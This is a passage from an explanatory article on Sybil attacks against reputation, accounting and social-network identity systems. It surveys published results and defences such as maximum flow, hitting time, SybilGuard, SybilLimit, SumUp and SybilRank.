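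The same proof works for every graph and every symmetric score that ranks one identity below another. Whoever controls the lower identity can copy the whole graph, and the copy includes a twin of the higher identity with the same score. With ten copies, Amy would control ten of the eleven identities tied at the top.

The theorem is about how members rank against each other. A symmetric score could prevent Sybils from ever raising Amy's score above its original value by dividing everyone's result by a number that grows quickly with the membership. But the honest members' scores would fall too, and Cass′ would still tie with Cass.

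Copying a network of a million members requires a million Sybils and a full list of the vouches, but attackers rarely need to copy the whole network. If the score is a count of vouches, Amy could match Cass's score by creating two Sybils that vouch for her.

### Scores computed from a chosen viewpoint

A seed breaks the symmetry, because no chain of vouches leads from an honest seed to Cass′. But a seed is not sufficient, since EigenTrust has one and M still gained. Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which a score with a chosen starting point is Sybilproof, and they distinguished two standards:

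- **Score-proof.** After an attack, none of the attacker's identities has a higher score than the attacker's single identity would have had.
- **Rank-proof.** None of the attacker's identities catches up with an honest identity that used to rank above the attacker.

The conditions concern how trust combines along a chain of vouches and across several chains. Suppose a score gives each chain from the seed a value, then combines the chains in the most favourable way that uses no part of a vouch twice. It is score-proof if:

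1. making a chain longer never raises its value;
2. adding or strengthening a chain never lowers the score;
3. dividing an honest vouch among several Sybils never raises the score.

To see why, take any Sybil and the chains that give it its score. By condition 1, cutting each chain at the first of the attacker's identities it reaches doesn't lower the chain's value. By condition 3, merging all the attacker's identities into one loses nothing either. The remaining chains consist only of honest people's vouches, so they were available before the attack. By condition 2, the attacker's original identity then scored at least as much as the Sybil does now.

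Maximum flow and the single best chain both meet the conditions:

| | Maximum flow, computed separately for each identity | Single best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a chain | The capacity of its narrowest vouch | The strengths of its vouches, each between 0 and 1, multiplied together |
| How chains combine | Add them, without exceeding the capacity of any vouch | Take the best one and ignore the rest |
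| Score-proof? | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-proof? | Only if the attacker cannot withdraw or reroute existing vouches | Yes |

EigenTrust fails because longer routes that loop through a Sybil add to M's score.

Maximum flow is not rank-proof because an attacker can rise in the ranking by lowering someone else's score. Suppose the seed vouches for Vera with capacity 2 and for Walt with capacity 1, and Vera vouches for Walt with capacity 2. Vera's score is 2 and Walt's is 3. Vera then splits herself into two identities, one that keeps the seed's vouch and one that vouches for Walt, with no link between them. Walt's score falls to 1, while Vera's first identity still has 2.

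*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as both score-proof and rank-proof. That is correct in the paper's model, where an attack can add identities and links but not change existing ones. On a website that lets members delete their vouches, Vera could overtake Walt without creating any Sybils.

Vera's trick fails if a member's score depends only on the single best chain. If Walt ranks above Vera, his best chain cannot run through her, because a chain that continued past Vera to Walt would be worth no more than Vera's own. So she cannot lower his score by changing her vouches. But the best chain ignores corroboration, so an honest member with three good vouchers may score no higher than a member with one. It also has the weakness that Levien and Aiken found in the shortest-path metric: an attacker needs to corrupt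 only one well-placed certifier.

Neither standard limits the total score of the attacker's identities. If Vera has a score of 2, she can create 1,000 Sybils and vouch for each with capacity 2, so that each also scores 2. The metric still counts as score-proof because no Sybil scores higher than Vera. This does no harm if Vera only wants her website to rank highly, but it matters a great deal if every identity with a score of 2 can ask for a favour.

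### Sybils that can ask for work

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as sending files or relaying messages. An accounting mechanism tracks who has contributed and who has only taken. Each member reports how much work it did for others and received from them, and nobody can check the reports. When several members ask another member, Ivy, for work, her software gives each of them a score that approximates their net contribution, and she serves the one with the highest score.

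Seuken and Parkes explain why positive results about reputation do not carry over to systems that score members on the work they do and receive. A report that Joe worked for Kim raises Joe's score and lowers Kim's, whereas a link to a website need not lower the rank of the page that makes it. A website's owner also cares only about the rank of the main site, but a member who creates Sybils can use each one to receive work without reducing their own score. Finally, receiving work uses up a member's score, while a popular website can keep its rank.

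In one possible attack, Joe does 10 units of work for Ivy, so her software gives his reports some weight. He then creates three Sybils and reports that each did 10 units of work for him. If this raises their scores enough, Ivy works for them. Once they have used up their scores, Joe replaces them with new ones.

Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if it brings in work at no cost, or if the ratio of work received to work done can grow without limit. If the ratio has a limit, the attack is weakly beneficial. They proved that a strongly beneficial attack exists against every accounting mechanism with four properties:

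- Members who have neither done nor received any work do not affect anybody else's score.
- Names do not matter. From Ivy's viewpoint, two strangers in the same position get the same score.
- There is some situation in which a single good report about a stranger raises the stranger's score.
- Nobody can gain by making a false report about work.

The second property is a weaker symmetry condition than the one in Cheng and Friedman's theorem. Ivy can still treat herself and her own experience as special, so this result also applies to scores computed from her point of view.

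The proof compares a real stranger with a Sybil. Suppose Kim does some work for Joe, and Joe's report about it raises her score enough for Ivy to work for her. By the last property, Joe loses nothing by reporting truthfully. Joe now creates a Sybil with no links, so by the first property every score stays the same. Ivy's software cannot distinguish the Sybil from Kim as she was before she did the work, so the same report about the Sybil must have the same effect. If Joe makes that report, Ivy will work for the Sybil although it has done no work.

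Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Ivy listens to Joe only because he has already worked for her, and the proof doesn't count that work against what the attack gains. If Joe did 10 units of work and his Sybil receives one, the attack has gained less than he put in. They report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

Stannat and colleagues restored the impossibility result by also assuming that a second Sybil in the same position does not lower the first one's score. Joe's 10 units of work can then support any number of Sybils. If each receives one unit, 1,000 Sybils receive 100 times what Joe contributed, and he can create more. Maximum flow satisfies the assumption when the software computes it separately for each identity.

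### How far can one member pass on trust?

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already proved a version that counts the attacker's initial work. They distinguished two kinds of trust by how many strangers a trusted member can recommend. Under strong transitive trust, Joe can do a fixed amount of work for Ivy and then get her to serve any number of members who have worked for him, while under weak transitive trust he only has to be able to get her to serve one such member.

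Seuken and Parkes studied mechanisms that ignore names and unconnected members and give nobody a reason to misreport. They proved that such a mechanism always allows strongly beneficial attacks if it has strong transitive trust. With weak transitive trust, it can avoid strongly beneficial attacks but not weakly beneficial ones.

A mechanism called Drop-Edge illustrates these limits. When Ivy chooses among several candidates, her software ignores everything the candidates have reported about their dealings with others. It then scores each candidate by the maximum flow of work from the candidate to Ivy minus the maximum flow from Ivy to the candidate. Candidates cannot improve their own scores by lying, but Joe can still help a Sybil when he is not a candidate.

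Two variants limit how much work a member can obtain for others by recommending them. In the first, Ivy's software keeps a separate tally of her trust in Joe's recommendations and reduces it whenever a member he recommended receives work. His Sybils can use up this tally while his own score stays intact, so he can benefit twice from the same contribution, but not endlessly. The second variant subtracts the work his Sybils receive from Joe's own score. This stops the attack, but a member who truthfully reports receiving help can also lose score as a result and may prefer to say nothing.

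| Mechanism | What the attacker can still do | What honest members lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Obtain unlimited work through new Sybils | Information in the candidates' own reports |
| First variant | Obtain some extra work, in limited proportion to work done | The ability to recommend many good newcomers on the strength of one contribution |
| Second variant | Nothing through false reports about Sybils | A reason to report truthfully, since recommendations cost the recommender |
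| The same score for everybody | Nothing through reports | Any means of telling contributors from free riders |

These results assume that creating an identity costs at least a tiny amount. Members who don't yet trust anybody start by working for a randomly chosen requester. If Sybils were free, an attacker could create many of them, collect a little of this introductory work with each, and then discard the Sybils.

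Credit networks avoid the impossibility results by requiring a member who vouches for somebody to pay if that person does not. An attacker who vouches for a Sybil must cover the Sybil's debts, which removes the profit. However, members need to trust one another before the system starts, which Seuken and Parkes consider unrealistic in many networks of strangers.

### Requiring several reports

Another option is to ignore a stranger until several members have reported on it. Seuken and Parkes (2011) propose a wrapper for an existing accounting mechanism. For a chosen number K, it recalculates each member's score with every possible group of up to K other members removed, and keeps the lowest result. If an attacker has at most K Sybils, one of these calculations leaves them all out.

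This provably stops strongly beneficial attacks by up to K Sybils, provided that the work a member has done limits the influence of that member's false reports. A weakly beneficial attack is still possible, for example if a Sybil does some real work and then makes a false report. The proof does not cover attackers with more than K Sybils.

This protection burdens honest newcomers, who need more people to report on them. If members meet at random, the probability of having K reports about somebody falls exponentially as K grows. Members who have similar tastes and deal with the same people repeatedly may have enough reports anyway. Seuken and Parkes suggest that K = 2 could be useful where most people can easily get a home and a work internet address but would find a third expensive.

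The calculation can also be slow. With 1,000 members, it covers 500,501 groups when K = 2, including the empty one, and more than 166 million when K = 3.

### Allowing a limited gain

Stannat and colleagues also give conditions under which the attacker's total reputation stays within a fixed multiple of what honest work earned, even with infinitely many Sybils. The most restrictive condition is that Sybils connected side by side to one attacker must not have a higher combined score than a single Sybil would receive in that position. Other conditions limit the total score along a chain of Sybils and the effect of having several routes to the same identity.

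PageRank and other random-walk scores meet the side-by-side condition. The drawback is that if one member introduces 50 genuine contributors, the 50 have to share the score that one would have received, however much each has done.

Limiting an attacker's reputation does not necessarily limit the work they can obtain from others. PageRank computed from one user's viewpoint cannot give any identity a score above 1, but Stannat and colleagues note that an attacker can still exploit it to obtain unlimited work by adding one Sybil and creating very strong links in both directions. They therefore also assume that limited reputation leads to limited work. Whether this is true depends on how members use the scores and on whether receiving work lowers a member's score.

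### Hitting time

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) removes PageRank's reward for loops. It defines an identity's reputation as the probability that a random walk reaches it before the first restart. The walk's later steps do not affect this probability, so an identity cannot change its own reputation by changing whom it vouches for.

In the example graph, M's reputation is therefore about 0.154 regardless of the number of Sybils. Hopcroft and Sheldon note that under PageRank, a page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with one other page.

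Hitting time is not fully rank-proof, because an identity can still lower others' reputations by withdrawing its vouches. Suppose Una has a reputation of 0.2 and Vince has 0.3. If more than 0.1 of Vince's reputation comes from walks that visit Una first, she can overtake him by cutting those routes. She cannot remove more than her own reputation of 0.2, so she cannot overtake anyone whose reputation is at least twice hers. Hopcroft and Sheldon also show that, with a restart chance of 0.15, she can match or overtake at most 13 identities whose reputations are at least 1.5 times her own.

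Sybils help an attacker directly only if walks can start at them. If a fraction ρ of walks starts at the Sybils, an attacker with reputation r can raise it to at most (1 − ρ)r + ρ. If all walks start from a fixed set of trusted points, ρ is zero and the attacker does not get this gain.

If walks start at every page with equal probability, an attacker who adds 10,000 pages to a web of a million has a ρ of about 0.0099. A reputation of 0.001 could then rise to at most 0.0109, an almost elevenfold increase. This is consistent with Cheng and Friedman's theorem, which rules out complete protection for such a symmetric score but does not rule out a limit on the attacker's gain.

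Hitting time stops M from boosting its own score, but M can still use Sybils to get many identities accepted. M can direct walks through its Sybils, and each of these walks visits about 6.7 of the attacker's identities on average before it restarts. M and its Sybils can therefore have a combined reputation of up to 0.154 × 6.67, or about 1.02. With a threshold of 0.01, PageRank limited the attacker to 15 identities. Honest members also score higher under hitting time, so a comparable threshold would be about 0.067, and at most 15 of the attacker's identities could pass, the same limit as under PageRank.

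Hitting time takes longer to compute than PageRank. Hopcroft and Sheldon's method for large graphs runs one PageRank calculation and then simulates walks from every identity. Their formula requires about 10,600 walks per identity to estimate the simulated part within 10 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence for each identity. Honest members far from the seed still get low scores, as they do under PageRank.

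### Hybrid scores and MeritRank

A hybrid mechanism averages a robust score with a more informative one that is easier to manipulate. If Sybils can add at most g to the informative score and nothing to the robust one, giving the informative score a weight of w limits the gain in the hybrid score to w × g. For example, M can use a Sybil to raise its EigenTrust score by about 0.098 but cannot raise its hitting-time reputation. In a hybrid that gives EigenTrust a weight of 25 per cent, M would gain about 0.025.

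This deters M if a Sybil costs more than the extra 0.025 is worth. M could still overtake an honest member who was only slightly ahead, and honest members get only a quarter of the benefit of the more informative score. Averaging also offers no protection if Sybils can raise the informative score without limit, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

MeritRank, a mechanism for online organisations that reward contributors from a shared treasury, is also designed to limit the benefit of Sybils rather than eliminate it. It uses random walks that start from the member who is evaluating others. Each walk has a fixed chance of stopping at every step, so Sybils further along a chain add less and less. MeritRank also reduces the scores of identities that walks reach mainly through a single point, such as M and its Sybils, which are all reached through D.

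The stopping rule alone limits the attacker's gain. Suppose a score counts how often walks visit an identity, and a walk stops with probability 0.15 after each visit. If M has no Sybils and vouches for nobody, a walk that reaches M visits it once. With any number of Sybils, such a walk visits M and its Sybils at most 1/0.15 times on average, so the attacker can multiply the total score by at most 6.67. Raising the stopping probability to 0.5 lowers the limit to 2, but it also leaves honest people several steps from the evaluator with scores near zero. The penalty for depending on a single point also hurts honest people, because it lowers the score of a newcomer who knows only one member.

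Even if each attacker can gain only a limited amount, many attackers together may still empty a treasury. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) instead proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do to honest users. If every Sybil counts as a separate user, the total damage can still grow with the number of Sybils, so this limit is most useful where new identities are scarce or expensive.

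## How do SybilGuard and SybilLimit use friendships to limit fake identities?

An attacker can usually create new identities easily, but befriending honest people takes time and persuasion. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses this difference to limit how many Sybils each user accepts. If an attacker has 100 friendships with honest people, all the Sybils connect to the honest users through those 100 links, called attack edges, however many Sybils there are. In a simulated network of a million honest users, SybilGuard accepts about 2,000 Sybils per attack edge, and its successor, SybilLimit, accepts about 10.

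In both systems, each user decides independently whom to accept, without a central server, and so acts as the seed of their own calculation. Yu and colleagues use "verifier" for the user who decides and "suspect" for the identity being considered.

### Why friendships are scarce

In SybilGuard and SybilLimit, friends are two people who know each other, such as colleagues or relatives, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. This is a much stronger relationship than being "friends" on most websites. Friends agree on a secret key by phone or in person, and their software uses the key to authenticate messages between them.

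Suppose Malory tricks Alice into becoming her friend, then creates 1,000 Sybils. Malory can give all of them the secret key she shares with Alice, but Alice's software will treat every message that uses this key as coming from Malory, so there is still only one attack edge. To get another, Malory has to befriend another person or persuade Alice to agree on a second key.

An attacker can also break into an honest user's account and inherit that user's friends. SybilGuard users are therefore supposed to limit their number of friends, for example to 30, so that one stolen account adds at most 30 attack edges. A network of hijacked computers adds no attack edges unless their owners already belong to the system.

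### Why fast mixing exposes a large group of Sybils

In the long run, a random walk on this network crosses every friendship equally often in each direction, so it visits people in proportion to how many friends they have. This requires a connected network with at least one odd-length loop, such as three people who are all friends. The mixing time is the number of steps a walk needs to get close to this long-run pattern from any starting point. Yu and colleagues count a walk as close enough when every event's probability is within about 1/n of its long-run value, where n is the number of honest users.

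Mixing time depends heavily on the shape of the network. If a million people stand in a ring and each knows only their two neighbours, a walk of k steps typically ends about √k places from its start, so it takes hundreds of billions of steps for the endpoint to become nearly independent of the start. If everybody also knows a few randomly chosen strangers, the mixing time falls to at most a fixed multiple of log n, where n is the number of people. Yu and colleagues call such a network fast mixing. For a million people, log n is about 14.

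Now suppose that a million honest users have 20 friends each, and 100 attack edges connect them to a million Sybils who have just as many friends among themselves. In the long run, a walk should spend half its time among the Sybils. But of the 20 million steps that walks can take from honest users, only 100 lead to a Sybil. Once a walk has mixed among the honest users, each step has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of leaving them, so the walk takes around 200,000 steps to reach the Sybils. The honest users' network alone might mix in 10 or 20 steps.

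The combined network mixes slowly because it has a narrow cut, with many identities on each side and few friendships between them. If the attacker had made only 100 Sybils, a walk would rarely visit them even in the long run, and the mixing time would look normal. Mixing time can therefore reveal a large group of Sybils behind a few attack edges, but not a small one.

A verifier could try to find the narrow cut directly, but this would require a map of the whole network, and finding the worst cut is NP-hard. The cut also does not show which side is honest, but Yu notes in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that an honest verifier can safely assume its own side is. Random walks rely on the same assumption but do not need a map. A short walk from an honest user will probably stay among honest users.

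### SybilGuard's random routes

An ordinary random walk makes a new choice at every visit, so nobody could check an attacker's claim about where a walk had gone. SybilGuard uses random routes instead, in which every user fixes the choices in advance. Suppose Lena has three friends, Max, Nora and Omar. Her software shuffles them once and stores the result:

| A route that reaches Lena from | always continues to |
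|---|---|
| Max | Nora |
| Nora | Omar |
| Omar | Max |

Each friend appears once in each column, which makes the table a permutation. It gives the routes two useful properties:

- **Routes converge.** Two routes that both reach Lena from Max will both go on to Nora. Once two routes have crossed the same friendship in the same direction, they stay together.
- **Routes can be traced back.** A route that goes from Lena to Nora must have come from Max. Anyone who knows the tables can follow it back to its start.

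A route can occasionally loop, which makes it less useful but not less secure. In the simulation, 99.3 per cent of routes had not looped after 2,500 steps.

### Registering keys and checking a suspect

Every user sends a public key along a route of w steps, and every user on the route records it. For each of Lena's friendships, her software keeps a list with w numbered places. Place 5 in her list for Max holds the key of the user whose route reaches her from Max at its fifth step. Because routes can be traced back, only one user can have such a route, so only one user's key belongs in each place.

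Lena then sends the list for Max to Nora. Nora's software moves every key down one place, drops the last one and puts Lena's key in place 1. Repeating this across the network registers each user's key along their whole route. A similar exchange in the opposite direction tells each user who is on their route.

To decide about a suspect, a verifier takes three steps:

1. The suspect sends the verifier a list of the users on the suspect's route.
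2. The verifier looks for a user who is also on the verifier's route.
3. The verifier asks that user whether the suspect's key is in one of their lists. If it is, the verifier's route accepts the suspect.

In the full version of SybilGuard, each user sends a route along each of their friendships. The verifier accepts a suspect if at least half of the verifier's routes intersect one of the suspect's routes.

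Using every friendship also prevents an attack that exploits changes in the network. Suppose Malory's route runs through Alice to Bo and Cy. When Alice makes a new friend, her table changes and Malory's route goes elsewhere. Bo and Cy still have Malory's old key, so she could register a second key on the new route and have both accepted. But another user's route now leads to the places that hold her old key, and that user's key will overwrite it.

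### How long should a route be?

Routes must be long enough that two honest users' routes are likely to meet. The calculation is the same as in the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. If two routes each visit 1,000 random users out of a million, they share an average of 1 user (1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000) and have a 63 per cent chance of sharing at least one. With 2,000 users each, the average rises to 4 and the chance to 98 per cent.

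A route therefore needs to visit on the order of √n independently chosen users. Consecutive users on a route are not independent, because each is a friend of the last. In the analysis, each independent visit takes about log n steps, so the route's length is on the order of √n log n. For a million users, √n log n is about 14,000, but the formula only describes how the length grows with n. In the simulation, 1,906 steps were enough for 95 per cent of pairs to meet.

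Routes must also be short enough to stay among honest users. Yu and colleagues proved that a random walk of w steps from an average honest user crosses one of g attack edges with probability at most gw/n, where n is the number of honest users. With 100 attack edges, 1,906 steps and 1,000,000 honest users, the bound is 100 × 1,906 / 1,000,000, or 19 per cent. Once a verifier's route enters the Sybil region, the attacker can pretend that any number of Sybils' routes meet it. Requiring half of the verifier's routes to agree makes a few such routes harmless.

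No user knows n, so each must estimate the right route length. A user takes a short random walk to a stranger and measures how far their two routes go before meeting. The user repeats this many times and multiplies the median distance by 2.1. In the simulation, estimates from 100 such samples were always within 150 steps of 1,906.

### Why each attack edge admits a limited number of Sybils

Suppose Malory's friendship with Alice is the only attack edge. A Sybil's route can meet an honest verifier's route only after crossing that edge. Because routes converge, all the Sybils' routes follow the same path from Alice onwards and differ only in how many steps they have left.

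Alice's list for Malory has 1,906 places, and Malory can fill them with any keys she likes but can't add more places. As Alice's friends pass the list on, it can lose Malory's keys but can't gain more of them. Even if Malory creates a million Sybils, the verifier can therefore accept at most 1,906 of them. With g attack edges and w places in each list, the limit is g × w.

Sybils that use the same attack edge also reach the meeting point through the same friendship. SybilGuard groups accepted identities by meeting point and the friendship they arrived through, so with g attack edges, at most g groups contain Sybils. A user with a digitally signed file could store copies in g + 1 different groups and be sure that an honest user holds at least one. With 100 attack edges, that takes 101 copies, so Yu and colleagues also wanted to limit the number of Sybils in each group.

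In the simulation with 2,500 attack edges, most routes stayed among honest users for 99.8 per cent of honest users, so the limit of g × w held for them. But that limit is almost 4.8 million Sybils, nearly five times the number of honest users, so the Sybils could still win any vote.

### SybilLimit's many short routes

Both of SybilGuard's weaknesses come from its long routes. The number of places per attack edge equals the route's length, and a longer route is more likely to reach the attacker. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the long routes with many short ones. In their simulation with a million users, each user had 10,000 routes of 10 steps.

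A user with 20 friends can send only 20 different routes through one set of tables, because the first step determines all the others. SybilLimit uses 10,000 routes per user, so it repeats the process 10,000 times, and every user shuffles a new table each time. Within each repetition, routes still converge and can be traced back. Verifiers' routes use a separate 10,000 sets of tables, which keeps them independent of the suspects' routes.

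To limit storage and traffic, a user's software can generate all its tables from one stored random number and combine the messages to each friend. Yu and colleagues estimated that an average user would send about 1.3 megabytes every few days under SybilLimit, compared with 0.4 megabytes under SybilGuard.

### Matching on final edges

In SybilLimit, users register their key only at the end of each route, under the last friendship the route crossed and the direction of crossing. Yu and colleagues call this last friendship the tail. A verifier accepts a suspect only if their routes share a tail and the user at its end confirms that the suspect registered there.

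After enough steps to mix, a route is about equally likely to end on any friendship, in either direction. This final friendship and its direction are the route's tail. The simulated network had 10.9 million friendships, so there were about 21.9 million possible tails. Two honest users with 10,000 tails each have on average 10,000² / 21.9 million, or about 4.6, in common, and a 99 per cent chance of sharing at least one. In general, the number of routes per user, r, must be on the order of √m, where m is the number of friendships among honest users.

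SybilGuard looks for a user who appears on both routes, whereas SybilLimit looks for a shared tail. Routes pass through people with many friends more often, so a place in a popular user's list would be worth more to an attacker. All tails are equally likely, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them.

In each repetition, an attack edge gives the attacker at most w tails among honest users, one for each number of steps a Sybil's route might have left. Over r repetitions this makes r × w tails. The attacker does best by giving each of them to a different Sybil. Each of the verifier's r tails matches any particular one with probability 1/(2m), so the average number of matches per attack edge is at most:

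r × (r × w) / (2m)

Because r² is proportional to m, the two cancel, leaving a constant multiple of w, which is of the order of log n. For the simulated network, the formula gives about 46, several times the roughly 10 Sybils accepted in the simulation, so the figure of 10 is an experimental result rather than a proven bound.

### The balance condition

A verifier with 10,000 routes may have some that reach the attacker. On the simulated network with 100 attack edges, roughly one route in 22,000 would do so, which gives an average verifier about one chance in three of having at least one. With 10,000 attack edges, an average verifier would have about 46. The attacker controls where these routes end and can claim that any number of Sybils have registered there, so a single route could admit an unlimited number of them.

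SybilLimit prevents this by limiting how many suspects each tail can admit. The verifier keeps a counter for every tail. When a suspect matches several tails, the verifier chooses the one with the lowest counter. If adding one would take that counter above a cap, the verifier rejects the suspect. Otherwise, it adds one and accepts the suspect. The cap is h × max(log r, a), where a is the average of all the counters. Yu and colleagues set h to 4.

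Honest suspects match tails roughly at random, so they spread out evenly. A verifier who has accepted a million honest users through 10,000 tails has an average of 100 per tail and a cap of 400. An escaped route can then admit about 400 Sybils. Accepting them adds only 0.04 to the average and 0.16 to the cap. Yu and colleagues proved that such increases shrink quickly enough to keep the total number of accepted Sybils within the order of log n per attack edge.

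Because users do not know m, they cannot calculate how many routes they need. Each verifier starts with one route and keeps doubling the number until about 95 per cent of a test sample passes. It finds the users in this sample by short random walks, and most of them are honest. An attacker can make the verifier stop too early only by creating false matches for honest users in the sample. Since the attacker cannot tell who is in the sample, these false matches help honest users in general to be accepted. Using fewer routes does not weaken the limit on Sybils.

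### What the two theorems guarantee

Both theorems assume that the network of honest users is fast mixing. They cover all but a small fraction of honest verifiers, and the verifiers left out are mostly those near attack edges. With high probability, each verifier covered accepts nearly all honest users and a limited number of Sybils:

- **SybilGuard** accepts of the order of √n log n Sybils per attack edge, provided that the number of attack edges grows more slowly than √n / log n.
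- **SybilLimit** accepts of the order of log n Sybils per attack edge, provided that the number of attack edges grows more slowly than n / log n.

The theorems do not give exact numbers for a network of a particular size. The figures below are Yu and colleagues' rounded results from the simulations with a million honest users.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
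| Sybils accepted with 100 attack edges | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to equal honest users | about 500 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges at which the limit stops | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |

Suppose a user stores three copies of a file with three randomly chosen accepted identities, and the attacker has 100 attack edges. Under SybilGuard, 200,000 of the 1.2 million accepted identities are Sybils, or one in six, so the chance that the attacker holds all three copies is 1 in 216. Under SybilLimit, only about one accepted identity in 1,000 is a Sybil, and the chance is about one in a billion.

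SybilGuard stops limiting the number of Sybils at around 15,000 attack edges, because more than half of all routes then reach the attacker. A verifier can no longer rely on a majority of routes, and the attacker can get any number of Sybils accepted. SybilLimit still works at that point. Its simulations end at about 100,000 attack edges, or one for every ten honest users, where Sybils make up half of the accepted identities. SybilLimit's theorem gives no guarantee once attack edges reach the order of n / log n.

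SybilLimit's guarantee also depends on the mixing time. Yu and colleagues judged routes of 10 to 15 steps sufficient on three real networks, but Yu points out that the number of accepted Sybils rises in proportion to the mixing time. If a network needed 100 steps instead of 10, SybilLimit would accept about ten times as many Sybils per attack edge and could withstand only about a tenth as many attack edges.

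### How much better could such a system be?

Any system that relies only on mixing time has to accept some Sybils. Suppose an attacker attaches a group of five Sybils to each of 100 honest users, using one attack edge per group. Yu and colleagues proved that a fast-mixing network stays fast mixing when small groups like these are added. The 500 Sybils look like small groups of newcomers who know one another and one existing member, so a system that accepts honest newcomers with those connections must also accept the Sybils.

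The same argument works for any fixed group size, so the number of accepted Sybils per attack edge cannot fall below a constant. SybilLimit accepts on the order of log n Sybils per attack edge, within a factor of log n of the best possible. More cryptography would not lower this bound, because the Sybils in the example do not need to break any rules. A system could do better only by using other information, such as how the newcomers behave.

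SybilLimit is therefore attack-resistant but not Sybilproof. Somebody with a single attack edge can still turn one identity into about ten.

### SumUp: counting votes

A voting site needs to limit fake votes on each article or video, rather than fake members. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, which starts from a trusted vote collector and uses maximum flow. Each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link along its path to the collector. If all links had a capacity of one, a collector with five friends could receive only five votes, but with a capacity of 1,000, a single attack edge could deliver 1,000 fake votes.

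SumUp therefore gives extra capacity only to links near the collector. The collector sends out C tickets. Each user who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among friends one step farther from the collector. A link's capacity is the number of tickets it carried plus one. Links beyond the point where the tickets run out have a capacity of one, so an attack edge there can deliver only one vote.

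Advogato's capacities also fall with distance from the seed, but they are the same for every calculation. SumUp adjusts C to the number of voters, starting at 100 and doubling it until the number of votes collected is less than half of C. This keeps C small because few people vote on any one item. On the news site Digg, 99 per cent of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, or about 1 per cent of active users.

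Tran and colleagues proved that each attack edge delivers on average one fake vote plus a term of the order of (C/n) log C, where C is the number of tickets and n is the number of users. The proof assumes that attack edges fall at random and that the network is an expander, meaning that every large group in it has many links to the rest. For a million users and 4,000 tickets, (C/n) log C is about 0.03. But with 100 attack edges, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one lies among the 4,000 users with tickets, where it may deliver more than one vote.

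If nearly everyone votes, the limit rises to the order of log n fake votes per attack edge. If the collector is friends with the attacker, a large share of the counted votes may be fake, and the average is no longer very informative. The limit also applies to each item separately, so an attacker with 100 attack edges can cast about 100 fake votes on every article.

Tran and colleagues deal with both problems by letting the collector report bogus votes. Each report adds a penalty to every link on the vote's path to the collector. SumUp gives fewer tickets to links with higher penalties and eventually removes them. Penalising the voter's identity would achieve little, because the attacker could replace it at once. Honest users who share a path with an attacker can also lose a link this way, so SumUp slowly restores removed links.

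### Gatekeeper: admitting members

Gatekeeper, which Tran and others published in 2011, sends out tickets from many randomly chosen users. It admits an identity only if tickets from a large enough share of these users reach it. A user near an attack edge may send many tickets to Sybils, but few of the chosen users are that close.

With k attack edges in a network of n users, Gatekeeper admits on the order of log k Sybils per attack edge. For 100 attack edges, log k is about 4.6, while log n for a million users is about 14. If the number of attack edges stays constant as the network grows, the number of Sybils per edge also stays constant, which is the best possible under Yu and colleagues' lower bound. The guarantee assumes a random expander network and holds only while k is at most on the order of n / log n.

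### SybilRank: ranking accounts for human review

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) present SybilRank in *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services*. It ranks all the accounts on a social network, rather than accepting or rejecting them, so that staff can inspect the most suspicious first. The network's operator already has the complete friendship graph, so it can run the calculation centrally.

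SybilRank starts by placing a fixed amount of trust on a few accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends. After about log n rounds, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result.

The rounds must stop early because, if they continued indefinitely, every account would end up with the same trust per friend, whether real or fake. After log n rounds, trust has spread almost evenly among the honest accounts of a fast-mixing network, but little has crossed the attack edges.

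In the earlier example of a million honest accounts with 20 friends each and 100 attack edges, about 100 / 20,000,000 of the trust crosses to the Sybils in a typical round. After 14 rounds, they have about 0.007 per cent of it. An honest account has roughly one 20-millionth of the trust for each of its friends, so a Sybil with only one friend needs that much to tie with it. The trust that crossed is therefore enough for about 1,400 Sybils, or 14 per attack edge.

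This rough calculation agrees with SybilRank's proven bound, which limits the number of Sybils ranked above honest accounts to the order of log n per attack edge. The bound requires a fast-mixing network and randomly placed attack edges. An attacker who befriends people close to the checked accounts can collect more trust, because most of the trust is still near those accounts in the first few rounds.

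Íntegro, a later system that Boshmaf (2016) compared with SybilRank, first predicts which honest users are likely to befriend fakes, then lets less trust pass through those users' friendships. Its bound depends on the total weight of the attack edges instead of their number, so it improves on SybilRank's bound only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

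## Do real social networks satisfy the assumptions behind these limits?

SybilLimit limits the number of accepted Sybils to about ten per attack edge only if honest users form a single fast-mixing network. The limit is also useful only if attackers can befriend few honest users, so that most Sybils have to link to one another. Studies since 2010 contradict each of these assumptions on some large networks. The theorems are still correct, but they guarantee much less where honest people form separate communities or accept friend requests from strangers.

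### How fast do real networks mix?

Yu and colleagues found that routes of 10 to 15 steps were long enough on three real networks: the social websites Friendster and LiveJournal, and DBLP, which links computer scientists who have written papers together. This was only indirect evidence of fast mixing, because they did not measure how closely the endpoints of such short walks match the long-run distribution. They also removed the people with the fewest connections before testing the networks.

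*Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, 2010) measured mixing directly on 15 datasets, the largest with 1.1 million people. It used the variation distance, the largest difference between the walk's current and long-run probabilities of being in any group of people. If the long-run probability of being in some group is 0.5 but the probability after 20 steps is 0.7, the variation distance at that step is at least 0.2.

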